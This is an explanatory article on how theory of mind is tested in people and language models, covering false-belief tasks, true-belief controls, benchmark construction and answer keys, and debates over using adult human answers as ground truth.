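# Testing theory of mind in language models: validity and the choice of ground truth

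## What theory of mind is and how it is tested

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others, and to use those states to predict and explain their behavior. People do this all day without noticing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman searching her purse. An onlooker concludes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there, even though the onlooker can't see her desire or her belief. In recent years researchers have tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on similar problems, and have disagreed sharply about what the answers mean.

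The term "theory of mind" comes from *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?* (1978), in which Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee called Sarah videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach some bananas. They froze each tape near its end and offered her two photographs, one showing a solution. When the bananas hung out of reach overhead, the correct photograph showed the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff proposed that she did so by attributing to the actor a purpose (he wants the bananas) and some knowledge (he knows how to get them). They called a system of such inferences a "theory" because mental states can't be observed directly and because the system can be used to predict behaviour. The word does not imply that Sarah, or anyone else, could state the theory.

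Two worries that recur in later work on language models already appear in Premack and Woodruff's 1978 paper. The first is that Sarah might have succeeded without using a theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff could show that she was not simply matching objects in the photograph to objects on the screen, since every scene contained all the objects. They admitted that this experiment could not rule out that she was completing sequences familiar from her own life. The second worry is about what makes an inference correct. They set aside, as too difficult for the time being, the question of whether a chimpanzee's inferences are accurate, and they explained "accurate" as making the inferences "on exactly the same occasions we do", which means agreeing with humans. Most tests of language models still treat accuracy as agreement with humans, often without any argument for doing so.

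Researchers disagree about how people infer what others think and feel. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) sets out three accounts: people apply something like a theory, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or use a specialised module in the brain. Cuzzolin also complains that research on machines has never had a formal definition of theory of mind.

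### False-belief tasks

Suppose a girl correctly thinks her marble is in a basket. A child who predicts that she will look there may be reasoning about her belief, or only about where the marble is. To tell which, an experimenter needs a case in which belief and reality differ. In a false-belief task, the experimenter asks what a character who lacks a piece of information will think or do.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the unexpected-transfer task in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith acted out the best-known version, the Sally-Anne test, with two dolls in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985). Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The correct answer is the basket. A child who ignores Sally's viewpoint and goes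 by their own knowledge points to the box.

The experimenter also asked where the marble really was and where it had been in the beginning. A child who gets either of these wrong has lost track of the story, so we can learn little from that child's answer about Sally. In a second run, the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket, which changed the tempting wrong answer. Of the 27 preschoolers without a diagnosis, 23 passed both runs. Of the 20 autistic children, 16 failed both. These 16 had followed the story, but each time they pointed to the marble's actual location, the box in the first run and the pocket in the second. Neither random pointing nor a preference for one container would produce that pattern.

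The other classic test is the unexpected-contents task, which Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer published in 1987. *Mental State Understanding in Children with Agenesis of the Corpus Callosum*, a study of children born without the main connection between the two halves of the brain, describes the usual script. An experimenter shows a child a Smarties box and asks what is in it, and the child says candies. The experimenter opens the box to show that it holds pencils, closes it again, and asks what the child's mother, who has not seen the pencils, will think is inside. The correct answer is candies, but three-year-olds usually ignore the mother's viewpoint and say pencils. The experimenter also asks what the child first thought was in the box, so the task also measures whether children can keep track of a change in their own beliefs, as Sobel (2023) points out in *Growing out of your own mind*.

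In both stories the belief is about the world, and psychologists call such beliefs first-order. A second-order belief is about another belief, such as what A thinks B thinks. The standard test is a story about an ice-cream van, which *An Experimental Study on Sarcasm Comprehension in School Children* and *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* both use. John and Mary see the van in the park, and it then moves to the church. Each of them is told about the move, but each wrongly thinks the other still believes the van is in the park. The respondent is asked where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream. The correct answer is the park. A respondent who ignores John's viewpoint says the church, where the van is and where Mary will probably go.

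A small change turns an ordinary transfer story into a second-order task. In the version used in *Normal Performance in Non-Visual Social Cognition Tasks in Women with Turner Syndrome*, the person who leaves the room peeks back and sees the object being moved, and the person moving it does not realise this. Mental states can be nested further ("Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win"), though Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four steps are enough to make humans uncomfortable.

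### True-belief controls

A respondent could pass every first-order story above by assuming that the character always believes the false option. To catch this, researchers use a true-belief control, a matched version of the story in which the character knows the truth. In this version, Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble, so she will look in the box, and a respondent who follows the crude rule answers incorrectly.

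Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) explain in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart* that psychologists originally introduced these controls to check why three-year-olds fail the false-belief task. If a child fails the false-belief story but passes the matching control, the story's length or wording is probably not the reason. Until recently, researchers rarely gave the controls to older children. When they did, they were surprised to find that children between about four and seven pass the false-belief task but fail the control. Children pass both only from the age of eight to ten.

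One explanation is that the children never reasoned about beliefs, and used a shortcut slightly better than the crude rule: a person who has seen everything acts successfully, and a person who has missed something makes a mistake. This shortcut gives the wrong answer in many true-belief stories, because the character leaves the scene at some point. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür suspected instead that the question was too silly. When an adult asks a six-year-old where a woman will look for something she has just watched go into a box, the child may suspect a trick and avoid the obvious answer. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür varied the task in seven experiments. The difficulty went away when they removed the spoken questions and, under some conditions, when the experimenter warned that some of the questions were meant for much younger children. It remained when someone who did not know the answer asked the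 question, and when the character's belief changed during the story. The evidence for their explanation is good, though not every result fits it. This matters for testing machines, because a respondent can fail a control for reasons that have little to do with theory of mind.

### From dolls to text

A researcher who gives such a task to a text-only language model has to describe in writing everything the dolls used to show: who was in the room, who left and what moved. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) retells the Sally-Anne test this way, with a sandwich that Sally leaves on the table and Anne moves under the couch.

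*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) uses newly written stories because the classic ones were probably in the models' training text. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label without looking inside. The story contains the words "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often, so a model cannot get the answer by counting them.

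The model then gets an unfinished sentence instead of a question. In it, Sam phones a friend to report that "she has just found a bag full of", and the model supplies what comes next. The correct completion is "chocolate", while "popcorn" ignores Sam's viewpoint. Kosinski chose this format because replies to an open question can be worded in too many ways, whereas the first word of a completion usually shows whether the model is right. A separate unfinished sentence, in which Sam opens the bag and looks in, replaces the old question about where the marble really was. Kosinski reset the model between the two sentences so that it could not see its earlier reply.

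Each story also has three true-belief controls. In the first, Sam looks inside before reading the label; in the second, the label is right; in the third, a cousin calls to tell her about the popcorn, and she believes the cousin. Kosinski also swapped popcorn and chocolate in the original and all the controls, which makes eight versions with two sentences each. A model had to get all 16 right to earn credit for the task, which is stricter than the usual practice with children.

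Moving the test to text makes it depend more on language, because a model needs language for every part of the task, while a child who watches dolls needs some to understand the question. Psychologists disagree about how much language the test should involve even for humans. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon, who argue that infants under two can pass once the task no longer relies on complex language, with others, such as Cecilia Heyes, who hold that only a language-based test can establish real understanding of false belief.

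### What counts as a right answer

Three terms are needed before the disagreements about language models make sense.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Kosinski recalls a famous intelligence test item that poor children got wrong because they did not know what a regatta was. The item was meant to measure reasoning, but for those children it measured knowledge of boat races. Hu and colleagues stress that a model may also pass a test, not just fail it, for reasons its designers never intended.

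Ground truth is whatever an evaluation treats as the correct answer, wherever that answer came from. If the answer sheet at a pub quiz gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a team that wrote Canberra loses the point. The team can show that the sheet is wrong by checking an encyclopedia, but some questions about minds have no comparable reference to check the answer against.

Internal coherence is agreement among a respondent's own answers, judged without asking whether they are correct. Imagine a witness who tells the police that she left a party at ten and went straight home, and later mentions dancing with the host there at midnight. The police do not need to know when she left to see that something is wrong. (A witness whose times all fit together may of course be lying as well.)

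The importance of ground truth is easy to overlook in the Sally-Anne test, because the story fixes what Sally saw and almost everybody agrees on what follows. Ground truth is harder to establish for desires. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of miniature scenes about a character called Jason, and one of them shows the problem. Jason stands in the corner of a room, beside a closed box and about fifty steps from a covered basket. He believes the box contains apples and the basket contains oranges. He opens the box, and the task is to infer what he wants.

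One model might answer that Jason likes apples and dislikes oranges, and another that he likes both and took what was nearer. Both answers explain what he did. The scene rules out only that he dislikes apples and likes oranges, since he would then have crossed the room. If the reader does not know Jason's beliefs either, more explanations are possible. In the full set of scenes, a sensible Jason opens the near box 85% of the time, so an onlooker learns little from watching him do it. Nobody can check which explanation is right, because Jason is a character in a four-line story that contains no further facts.

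A researcher who wants to score the two models needs an outside standard. She could show the scene to a hundred adults and count the majority's answer as correct. Or, without deciding what Jason likes, she could check each model's consistency by asking which container a man would open if he shared Jason's beliefs and liked apples and oranges equally. If the model that said "he likes both" now predicts the basket, its two answers conflict.

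Researchers have used or proposed four standards for judging theory of mind in a model. The usual one is that a model should give the answers adult humans give, and James Strachan and colleagues follow it in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), which compares models with people. Hu and colleagues want researchers to look beyond the answers and ask whether a model arrives at them by the same kind of computation as people do. Muchovej and colleagues would judge a model by its internal coherence, so a model whose predictions and explanations fit together could have a theory of mind even if it were wrong about people. The last standard is successful action. It responds to a complaint, reported in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), that most benchmarks test only "literal" theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent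 will do, and neglect "functional" theory of mind, which is acting well in response to that agent's behavior.

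## How benchmark items are written, keyed and scored

A theory of mind benchmark is a large set of short stories with questions, an answer key, and usually a few answer options for each question. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which later researchers still use, includes the following item. Wang Hong makes dinner. Her partner Cao Sheng takes a bite and asks whether it has been a long time since they bought salt. The question is what he really wants to say. The options are that he is asking whether the salt has run out, that he needs more salt than he used to, that the dinner is not salty enough, and that they should buy more ingredients.

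Most readers will choose the dinner. To turn a story like this into a published score, researchers decide who writes the item, what the wrong options are, who determines the right one, and how to mark a model's reply. Any of these decisions can change the score even when the model is the same.

### Writing and checking the items

Chen and colleagues wrote their stories by hand, taking ideas from posts on Reddit, Weibo and similar sites. They wanted everyday situations that were not in any model's training text. Writing by hand is slow, and some of the abilities they test have only 20 items.

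A script can produce items faster by filling a template with names, objects and containers. It also records who was in the room when something moved, so it produces the answer key along with the story. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) used 3,000 stories of this kind, 600 for each level from plain factual questions up to fourth-order beliefs. However, templated stories are much alike, so a model that has seen many of them in training may do well on the rest for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues suspect this of their own false-belief items, which follow a strict template. One version of GPT-4 scored 90.8% on them in Chinese, compared with 86.8% for the human participants.

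Language models now write items too. For *CogToM* (2026), Tong, Yue and colleagues had GPT-5.1 expand a small set of examples and then had students check the results. In *ToMATO* (2025), language models play characters in a conversation and write out the characters' thoughts as they go. The question asks what a character was thinking at a certain turn, and the correct option is the thought the model wrote at that turn.

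People who write wrong options by hand tend to make them shorter than the correct one, so a model can gain points by picking the longest. *ToMATO* avoids this by taking its three wrong options from other thoughts that the same character voiced in the same conversation. But some of these may also be true, since a character who wanted to go home in the second turn probably still wants to in the fifth. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* left out all the yes/no questions from the ExploreToM benchmark because their answers were highly biased, which would let a model score well by repeating the more common answer.

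Someone other than the writer then tries the items, and the team repairs or discards the ones that cause problems. Mistakes still get through. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-ToM*, put nine existing benchmarks into a single format and dropped 50 of the 1,250 questions from one of them, BigToM, because the stories left out the event that the correct answer depended on. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) uses corrected versions of its benchmarks, after earlier researchers found errors in the originals.

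Answer keys can contain many errors even when the questions are about objects in photographs, which ought to be easier to settle than what a colleague is feeling. POPE is a benchmark that asks whether a given object appears in a photograph. For *RePOPE* (2025), two people rechecked all 500 of its images. Among the questions keyed "yes", they found that 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% had no clear answer.

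### Turning a reply into a score

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that 39 studies, about 80% of those it classified, scored models automatically against a ground truth. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to score this way. A computer can mark the salt question by checking for one letter, so nobody has to decide whether an answer is close enough.

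The multiple-choice format has several drawbacks. Random guessing scores about 50% with two options and 25% with four, so an average over both kinds of item is hard to interpret. Some models are biased toward a particular letter, so Chen and colleagues shuffled the options five times for most models and took the most frequent choice. The options also include the correct answer, and a model that recognizes "the dinner is not salty enough" might never have produced it unprompted. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) objects more generally that the chosen letter doesn't show whether the model understood the question.

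Chen and colleagues' prompt also instructs the model to pick a letter at random if the story gives too little information to answer. A model that correctly notices the missing information therefore scores the same as one that is guessing.

Scoring also needs a rule for unreadable replies, which Chung and colleagues count as errors. In one of their tests, a model had to pick both an answer and a reason for it. Jev, a system built to return choices and probabilities instead of prose, got both right 78.2% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna did so 77.6% of the time. But 7.5% of Jev's replies were invalid or failed, compared with less than 0.1% of Luna's, so Jev lost many of its points for reasons other than mistakes about mental states.

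A free-text question does not list the correct answer among options. A model might write that Cao Sheng finds the food bland, and a human grader would accept it. But human graders cost money, and they will disagree about answers such as "he is annoyed with Wang Hong". A second language model can grade cheaply, but the score then depends on which model is used. A lenient one can add more than ten points, as the OmniToM results below show.

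A researcher can also score a model without having it write a reply. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a model the story, the question and the options, followed by "Answer:", and computes how probable each option is as the next piece of text. This always yields a result, and it shows whether two options were close in probability. It can also penalize longer options, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. A four-word option whose words each have a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, which is lower than a one-word option at 0.1. The method also doesn't let the model reason before it answers, and it works only where outsiders can see the probabilities.

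### Where the answer key comes from

All of these methods compare a model's output with a key, and researchers can get a key from at least seven sources.

| Source of the key | Example | How the key can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logic of the story | Sally did not see Anne move the marble, so she will look in the basket. | The story leaves out an event that the answer needs. |
| Authors' agreement | The writers of the salt item agree that Cao Sheng is complaining about dinner. | The writers share a background, or talk each other round. |
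| Majority of adult respondents | Eighty of a hundred adults think a character is embarrassed, so "embarrassed" is correct. | Most people make the same mistake. |
| Expert scoring manual | A psychologist gives two points for explaining a lie by the liar's motive, and one for merely noticing it. | The manual does not foresee a good answer. |
| The target person's own report | The woman searching her purse explains that she wanted her keys. | She misremembers, or would rather not say. |
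| Recorded behavior | Security footage shows which shelf a shopper went to. | The shopper took a wrong turn. |
| Mathematical model of rational action | A formula that weighs Jason's likings against his walk gives an 85% chance that he opens the near box. | Real people are less rational than the formula. |

One benchmark often takes its answer key from several sources. ToMBench's false-belief answers follow from the story, while the answer to its salt item depends on what the authors took a man to mean by a remark at dinner. Scoring manuals usually come with established psychological tests such as the Faux Pas Test. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) gave that test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in English and German. Keys based on reports or recorded behavior usually require real people. This is one attraction of frameworks such as SUITE, which Cuzzolin describes as using naturally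 occurring social discourse. *ToMATO* is an exception, because its key consists of a character's own reports but a language model plays the character.

Some items have no single right answer, whatever the source. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) describes two main remedies. A team can find and discard these items, or keep them and ask the model to predict how answers from trustworthy people are split. If six people in ten think a character is embarrassed and four think she is angry, the model should predict roughly that split.

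A benchmark's key determines which answers count as correct. The human baseline, which is easily confused with the key, is the score that a sample of people gets against it. The distinction matters for an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. In a 2007 study of the same problem by Birch and Bloom, adults who knew where the object really was let this knowledge inflate their estimates, a mistake known as the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 did not make this mistake, so by the logic of the story it did better than the adults. If the adults' estimates were the key, GPT-5 would lose marks for not sharing their error.

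*Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which tests models on British public-health advice, assesses item quality and human performance separately. Its researchers first reviewed 800 questions to estimate how many were invalid or ambiguous, and they ran a separate exercise to set the human baseline. Doing the same for theory of mind could show how much of people's shortfall comes from their own mistakes and how much from flawed items.

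### ToMBench and its human baseline

ToMBench has 2,860 questions covering eight established psychological tasks (including false belief, hinting and faux pas recognition) and 31 abilities from ATOMS, a catalog that psychologists compiled. Chen and colleagues wrote the items in Chinese, had GPT-4 translate them into English, and checked the translations by hand.

To settle the answer key, one author answered another's items. If their answers differed, the two discussed the item and changed it if necessary, and a third author joined in if they still could not agree. Final agreement was 99.4%, measured after these discussions and changes. Chen and colleagues do not report how often two authors chose the same answer before any discussion.

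For the human baseline, 20 graduate students were paid $15 each to complete the Chinese version "together", which could mean that they divided up the items or that they conferred. They averaged 85.4% across the eight tasks. The best model, a version of GPT-4, averaged 75.3%, and Chen and colleagues concluded that language models did not yet have a human-level theory of mind.

The students disagreed with the key on about one question in seven. Some of these disagreements were surely the students' mistakes, since they missed 17.5% of the unexpected-contents items, where the story determines the answer. In other items, the problem seems to be the key. The authors agreed completely on their 20 items about emotion regulation, yet the students matched the key only 70% of the time. In one of these items, a man shows his coworker Li Jun an absent colleague's leave slip. Li Jun thinks about it, says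 nothing and carries on working. The question is what he does next. One option is that he decides the colleague had good reason to take the day off, and another is that he ignores the matter and gets on with his job. Nothing in the story rules out either.

Part of the ten-point gap between GPT-4 and the students was still a real weakness in the model. In one item, a robot on a space station knows nothing about plants. It sways and bends down, much as flowers sway and people stoop to smell them, and the question is what it is imitating. The correct answer is another robot picking something up, because the robot can't imitate a flower if it has never heard of one. The students answered 93.3% of the 30 items of this kind correctly, and the same version of GPT-4 answered 26.7% correctly in English. The key for these items follows from the story, so there is little to dispute.

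The students' similarity to the authors may explain another part of the gap. Both groups were Chinese speakers at universities, and people with similar backgrounds tend to agree on items that depend on manners or tact, whether or not they are better at reading minds.

Results for newer models also cast doubt on parts of the key. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) gave most of ToMBench's questions to models from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99% of the hinting questions and 91% of the false-belief questions, but only 65% of those about persuasion and 63% of those about scalar implicature, which depend on phrases like "almost every" and need some arithmetic. The students had also done worst on these two tasks, at 70% and 75.5%. The arithmetic may explain the low scores on scalar implicature, but not those on persuasion. In one persuasion item, a six-year-old wants to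 go to an amusement park that her father finds noisy. She can tell him how much it would mean to her or suggest going early, when it is quieter. A child might sensibly try either, so a respondent who misses the keyed answer has not necessarily misread the father.

Scores also depend on which questions researchers use and how they ask them. Chen and colleagues reported 59.5% for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on the English ToMBench. Chung and colleagues reported 75.1% for the same version, using their own prompt and a subset of 730 questions. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and the students. GPT-5.6-Luna, almost three years newer, scored 73.8% on the subset, so a difference of a few points on these questions hardly measures progress.

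Chen and colleagues also scored the answers more strictly, counting a story as passed only if the respondent answered every question about it correctly. (FANToM, a benchmark of conversations, has a similar rule.) The students' score fell to 71.8% and GPT-4's to 55.6%, widening the gap from 10.1 points to 16.2. Chen and colleagues read this as a sign that models don't grasp whole situations the way people do.

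Random mistakes alone would produce much the same result. If one respondent gets 85% of questions right and another gets 75%, and both make their mistakes at random, then on stories with three questions each the first will pass 61% (0.85³) and the second 42% (0.75³). The gap grows from 10 points to 19, although neither respondent has any special trouble with whole stories. The widening in ToMBench is therefore weak evidence for anything beyond the original gap. It also varied by type of story. On stories about unexpected emotions the gap grew from 12.6 points to 29, while on false-belief stories the students and GPT-4 both ended up at 59%.

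### OmniToM and lists of beliefs

Bawatneh and colleagues, who published OmniToM in May 2026, have a different objection to multiple choice. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but still be wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes, for instance by assuming he knows that she now thinks the ball is in the basket. A question about where Bob will look can't reveal this mistake.

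OmniToM therefore has the model write everything down. The model reads one of 895 stories from ToMBench and lists the facts of the story and the relevant beliefs of each character, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. The score for the list, called F1, combines precision P (the share of the model's entries that match an entry in the key) with recall R (the share of the key's entries that the model found):

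F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that lists every belief it can think of gets high recall but low precision, and a very cautious one gets the reverse, so neither scores well. In a separate step, the model receives a finished list of beliefs and labels each one in seven ways, for example as true or false, as stated or implied, and as private, shared or public.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the key's 22,343 entries. People had spent about 1,100 hours developing the scheme and working through 21 other stories by hand. Bawatneh and colleagues compared several models with this human work and chose Claude because it came closest, with an F1 of 72.9 and 94.4% of the labels correct. They did not audit the finished set. The key therefore depends indirectly on human agreement, which was itself imperfect. When two experts compared the lists they had written independently, 84% of the entries needed no correction.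 Since two lists can express the same belief in different words, the benchmark uses GPT-5 to judge whether entries match. GPT-5 agreed with human judges 88% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists scored highest, with an F1 of 61.6. 100 is the wrong comparison for that score. F1 is the same whichever of two lists is the key, so even the human-written lists would score only about 73 against Claude's, at least on those 21 stories.

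Every model scored lower on the characters' beliefs about the facts of the stories than on the facts themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 53 on beliefs and 78 on facts. Some of the drop may come from the answer key, because there are more reasonable ways to list what a character believes than to list what happened. Models also did badly at labelling pieces of information as private, shared or public. The key is less of a concern here, since every model labels the same entries. Models got between 56% and 75% of the labels right, while always giving the most common label would have earned 50%. The three human annotators all gave the same answer 86% of the time.

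Bawatneh and colleagues also tested how much the list scores depended on which model wrote the lists and which model acted as judge. When they replaced Claude's lists with lists by Mistral Large, the models' scores rose by 1.6 to 7.1 points. When they kept Claude's lists but replaced GPT-5 as judge with Llama 3.3 70B, which agreed with people less often, scores rose by 14.3 to 18.8 points. The ranking of the models changed little in either case, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

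The models ranked differently on lists than on multiple choice, however. Gemma 3 27B came second of nine at making lists but last at answering ToMBench's questions about the same stories, behind much smaller models. Bawatneh and colleagues also found stories for which a model answered every question correctly but listed an absent character as knowing what happened.

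## The view that models should match adult human answers

Researchers usually judge a model's theory of mind by whether it answers questions about other people as adults would. Hu and colleagues call this "behavior-matching". If a person and a model both read that Sally left before Anne moved the sandwich off the table, and both answer that Sally will look on the table, the model meets this standard regardless of how it arrived at the answer.

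### The case for a human standard

Adults are the only undisputed example of theory of mind, the ability to connect what others do to what they believe and want. Researchers still argue about whether chimpanzees and infants under two have it. Adults are therefore the obvious comparison for a machine, and if ordinary adults failed to meet a proposed standard, most people would conclude that it measured something else. But a single example doesn't show which of its features matter, and adults' answers reflect their manners, haste and boredom with the survey as well as their understanding of minds.

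People also use models to understand other people. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot whether a draft email sounds cold. If most adults would find it cold, the recipient probably will too, and a clever interpretation of it as warm won't help the manager. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) compared models with adults rather than children in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, partly because models mostly talk to adults. The argument for matching adult answers is strongest for questions about how a remark will come across. It is weaker when the answer depends on one particular person, since a hundred adults may agree that a colleague is angry when she actually has a toothache.

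Another argument for matching adult human answers is that psychologists have spent decades improving the tests, writing matched controls and scoring manuals and collecting results from thousands of children and adults. This is the weakest part of the case, because they designed the controls to catch the mistakes people make. A child who takes the Sally-Anne test has to set aside what she knows about the marble. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues point out that a machine with no viewpoint of its own may have nothing to set aside. The task could then be easy for it for a reason that has little to do with understanding Sally.

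Finally, human scores help us interpret a model's score. A score of 75% looks mediocre on its own, but not if people get 76%. We can also use human answers to find bad questions. When Strachan and colleagues gave 757 people some altered false-belief stories that GPT models tend to fail, the people failed half of them too, which suggests that not every failure should be blamed on the models.

### Correct answers and typical answers

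A model can match adults by giving their most common answer or by giving each answer as often as they do. Suppose 70 out of 100 adults think a character is embarrassed, 30 think she is angry, and the answer key lists "embarrassed". A model that always answers "embarrassed" gets full marks. A model that answers "embarrassed" 70% of the time and "angry" otherwise scores 70%, but it reproduces the adults' answers much better.

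A model that makes fewer mistakes than people does better if the target is the correct answer, but worse if the target is the whole distribution of human answers, mistakes included. GPT-5, for instance, avoided the curse of knowledge, which made it less like an adult in this respect. The right target depends on the use. Someone who wants advice about a friend needs the correct answer, while a company predicting how customers will react to an announcement needs a model that also reproduces their misunderstandings.

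Most research judges models against the correct answer. An exception is a study by Trott and colleagues, described in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*. They measured how well people's answers in a false-belief task could be explained by the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the possible answers. If the probabilities explained everything, exposure to language might be enough to produce human answers. If the character's knowledge still made a difference after the probabilities were accounted for, people were probably drawing on more than exposure to language. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-3 did poorly both at matching people's answers and at explaining them. GPT-3 is now a very old model, so this result is a poor guide to how a current one would do.

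### Kosinski and the six-year-olds

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023), the first study to attract wide attention, compared models with children. It reported that davinci-001, an early version of GPT-3, solved about 40% of its false-belief tasks, comparable to a child of three and a half. Its successor, davinci-002, solved 70%, comparable to a six-year-old. The next version, davinci-003, solved 90%, and GPT-4 solved 95%.

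Most of these scores fell when the test became stricter. Reviewers asked Kosinski to correct the stories, and he added the true-belief controls. A model now had to get all 16 sentences of a task right. Davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60% with the corrected stories, and to 20% with the controls. Davinci-002, which Kosinski had earlier compared to six-year-olds, solved 5%. In the final study of 11 models, the smaller and older ones solved no tasks. GPT-4 still solved 75%, which Kosinski again compared to the performance of six-year-olds.

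The controls were clearly worth adding, but requiring 16 correct answers makes a model fail a task over a single slip. A model that completed 90% of the sentences correctly, with random mistakes, would solve only 19% of the tasks (0.9¹⁶). A model could therefore score 20% and still get most sentences right. Real mistakes probably cluster in particular controls, so this calculation doesn't estimate davinci-003's accuracy on single sentences.

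The comparison with six-year-olds is loose for a related reason. The children's figure comes from a meta-analysis of 178 studies of false-belief tasks, and such studies don't usually require children to pass controls as well. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür explain that children between about four and seven often fail true-belief controls. Six-year-olds might therefore score far below 75% under Kosinski's rule, so the comparison could easily be unfair to GPT-4. Kosinski also had no adult sample, so we have to assume that adults would give the correct completions, which follow from the stories.

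Kosinski showed GPT-4 some stories one sentence at a time. After reading only that a bag was full of popcorn, the model had Sam tell her friend about popcorn in 98.8% of completions. It began to shift toward "chocolate" when the story mentioned the false label, and settled there once the story made clear that Sam had not looked inside. This is better evidence than a single correct answer, because the model changed its prediction at the points where Sam's belief should change. But the model may still have learned to predict a mistake after phrases like "doesn't look inside".

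He also found that models' scores on his two types of task, unexpected contents and unexpected transfer, correlated at 0.98, and he took this as a sign that one ability underlies both. The correlation does not establish this. Several of the 11 models scored zero on both types and the newest did best on both, so almost any two tests of reading comprehension might have correlated strongly. GPT-4 also solved 90% of the contents tasks but only 60% of the transfer tasks, which is a large gap if both depend on a single ability.

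Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) replied to the study in a letter, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, asking for more alternative explanations to be ruled out, including learned associations. They recommend building up a case gradually from several kinds of evidence, as researchers on animal minds have done.

### Five tests and the faux pas puzzle

Strachan and colleagues tested both adults and language models on false belief, irony, hints, faux pas and a set of "strange stories", in which the respondent explains why a character said something that was not literally true. Respondents wrote answers in their own words, and human coders marked them. Of the study's 1,907 human participants, 250 took the main battery, about 50 for each test. Each model took every test 15 times, with a new chat for each attempt.

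| Test | GPT-4 compared with people | GPT-3.5 compared with people | LLaMA2-70B compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Both near perfect | Both near perfect | Both near perfect |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Strange stories | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Much worse | Better |

Fifteen chats with one model show how consistently that model answers, unlike a test of fifteen different people. "Better" here therefore means that GPT-4 would probably outscore the average person on these stories again. The result is weaker evidence about stories in general.

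The models may also have seen the answers during training. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, says that GPT-4's training data probably included published theory of mind tests. To guard against this, Strachan and colleagues wrote new items for every test except irony, whose items were not publicly available. GPT-4 did no worse on the new hinting items and strange stories than on the old ones, so it had not simply memorized the wording. The check is weaker for false belief and faux pas, as they admit, because the new stories have the same structure as the old ones.

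Oddly, the last row of the table shows that the weakest of the three models beat people on the one test that GPT-4 failed. In one of the test's stories, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get some new ones. The scored question was whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no. GPT-4 correctly answered that Jill would be hurt, but replied that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. Only two of the 349 responses from the GPT models stated that the speaker did know.

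Strictly speaking, GPT-4 had a point, because the story never states what Lisa knew, and she might have been spiteful. But adults usually assume that a friend would not say such a thing on purpose.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might identify both possibilities but be unable to rank them, or it might identify the more likely one but be too cautious to commit to it. To test these, they reworded the question to ask whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 answered every item correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved a great deal, though it still missed the faux pas in about 9% of cases. These results support the third explanation. The caution may come from training that discourages models from making up details.

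But the correct answer was still always "didn't know", so a model that always gave that answer would also get full marks. For a second follow-up, the researchers therefore wrote stories with three possible endings. In one story, Michael, who was awkward and wrote poetry at school, meets Amanda from his old English class at a reunion. Amanda either hopes aloud that the awkward poet from her class isn't there, asks where the bar is, or asks Michael whether he still writes poetry. The first ending suggests that she doesn't recognize him, the second leaves it open, and the third suggests that she does.

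A new sample of 900 people changed their answers depending on the story's ending, and so did GPT-4. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish the question about poetry from the question about the bar. It also always reported that somebody in the story had said something offensive, even when Amanda was only looking for a drink. Its perfect faux pas score therefore probably came from a habit of answering the same way, which the test could not detect because all its items had the same correct answer.

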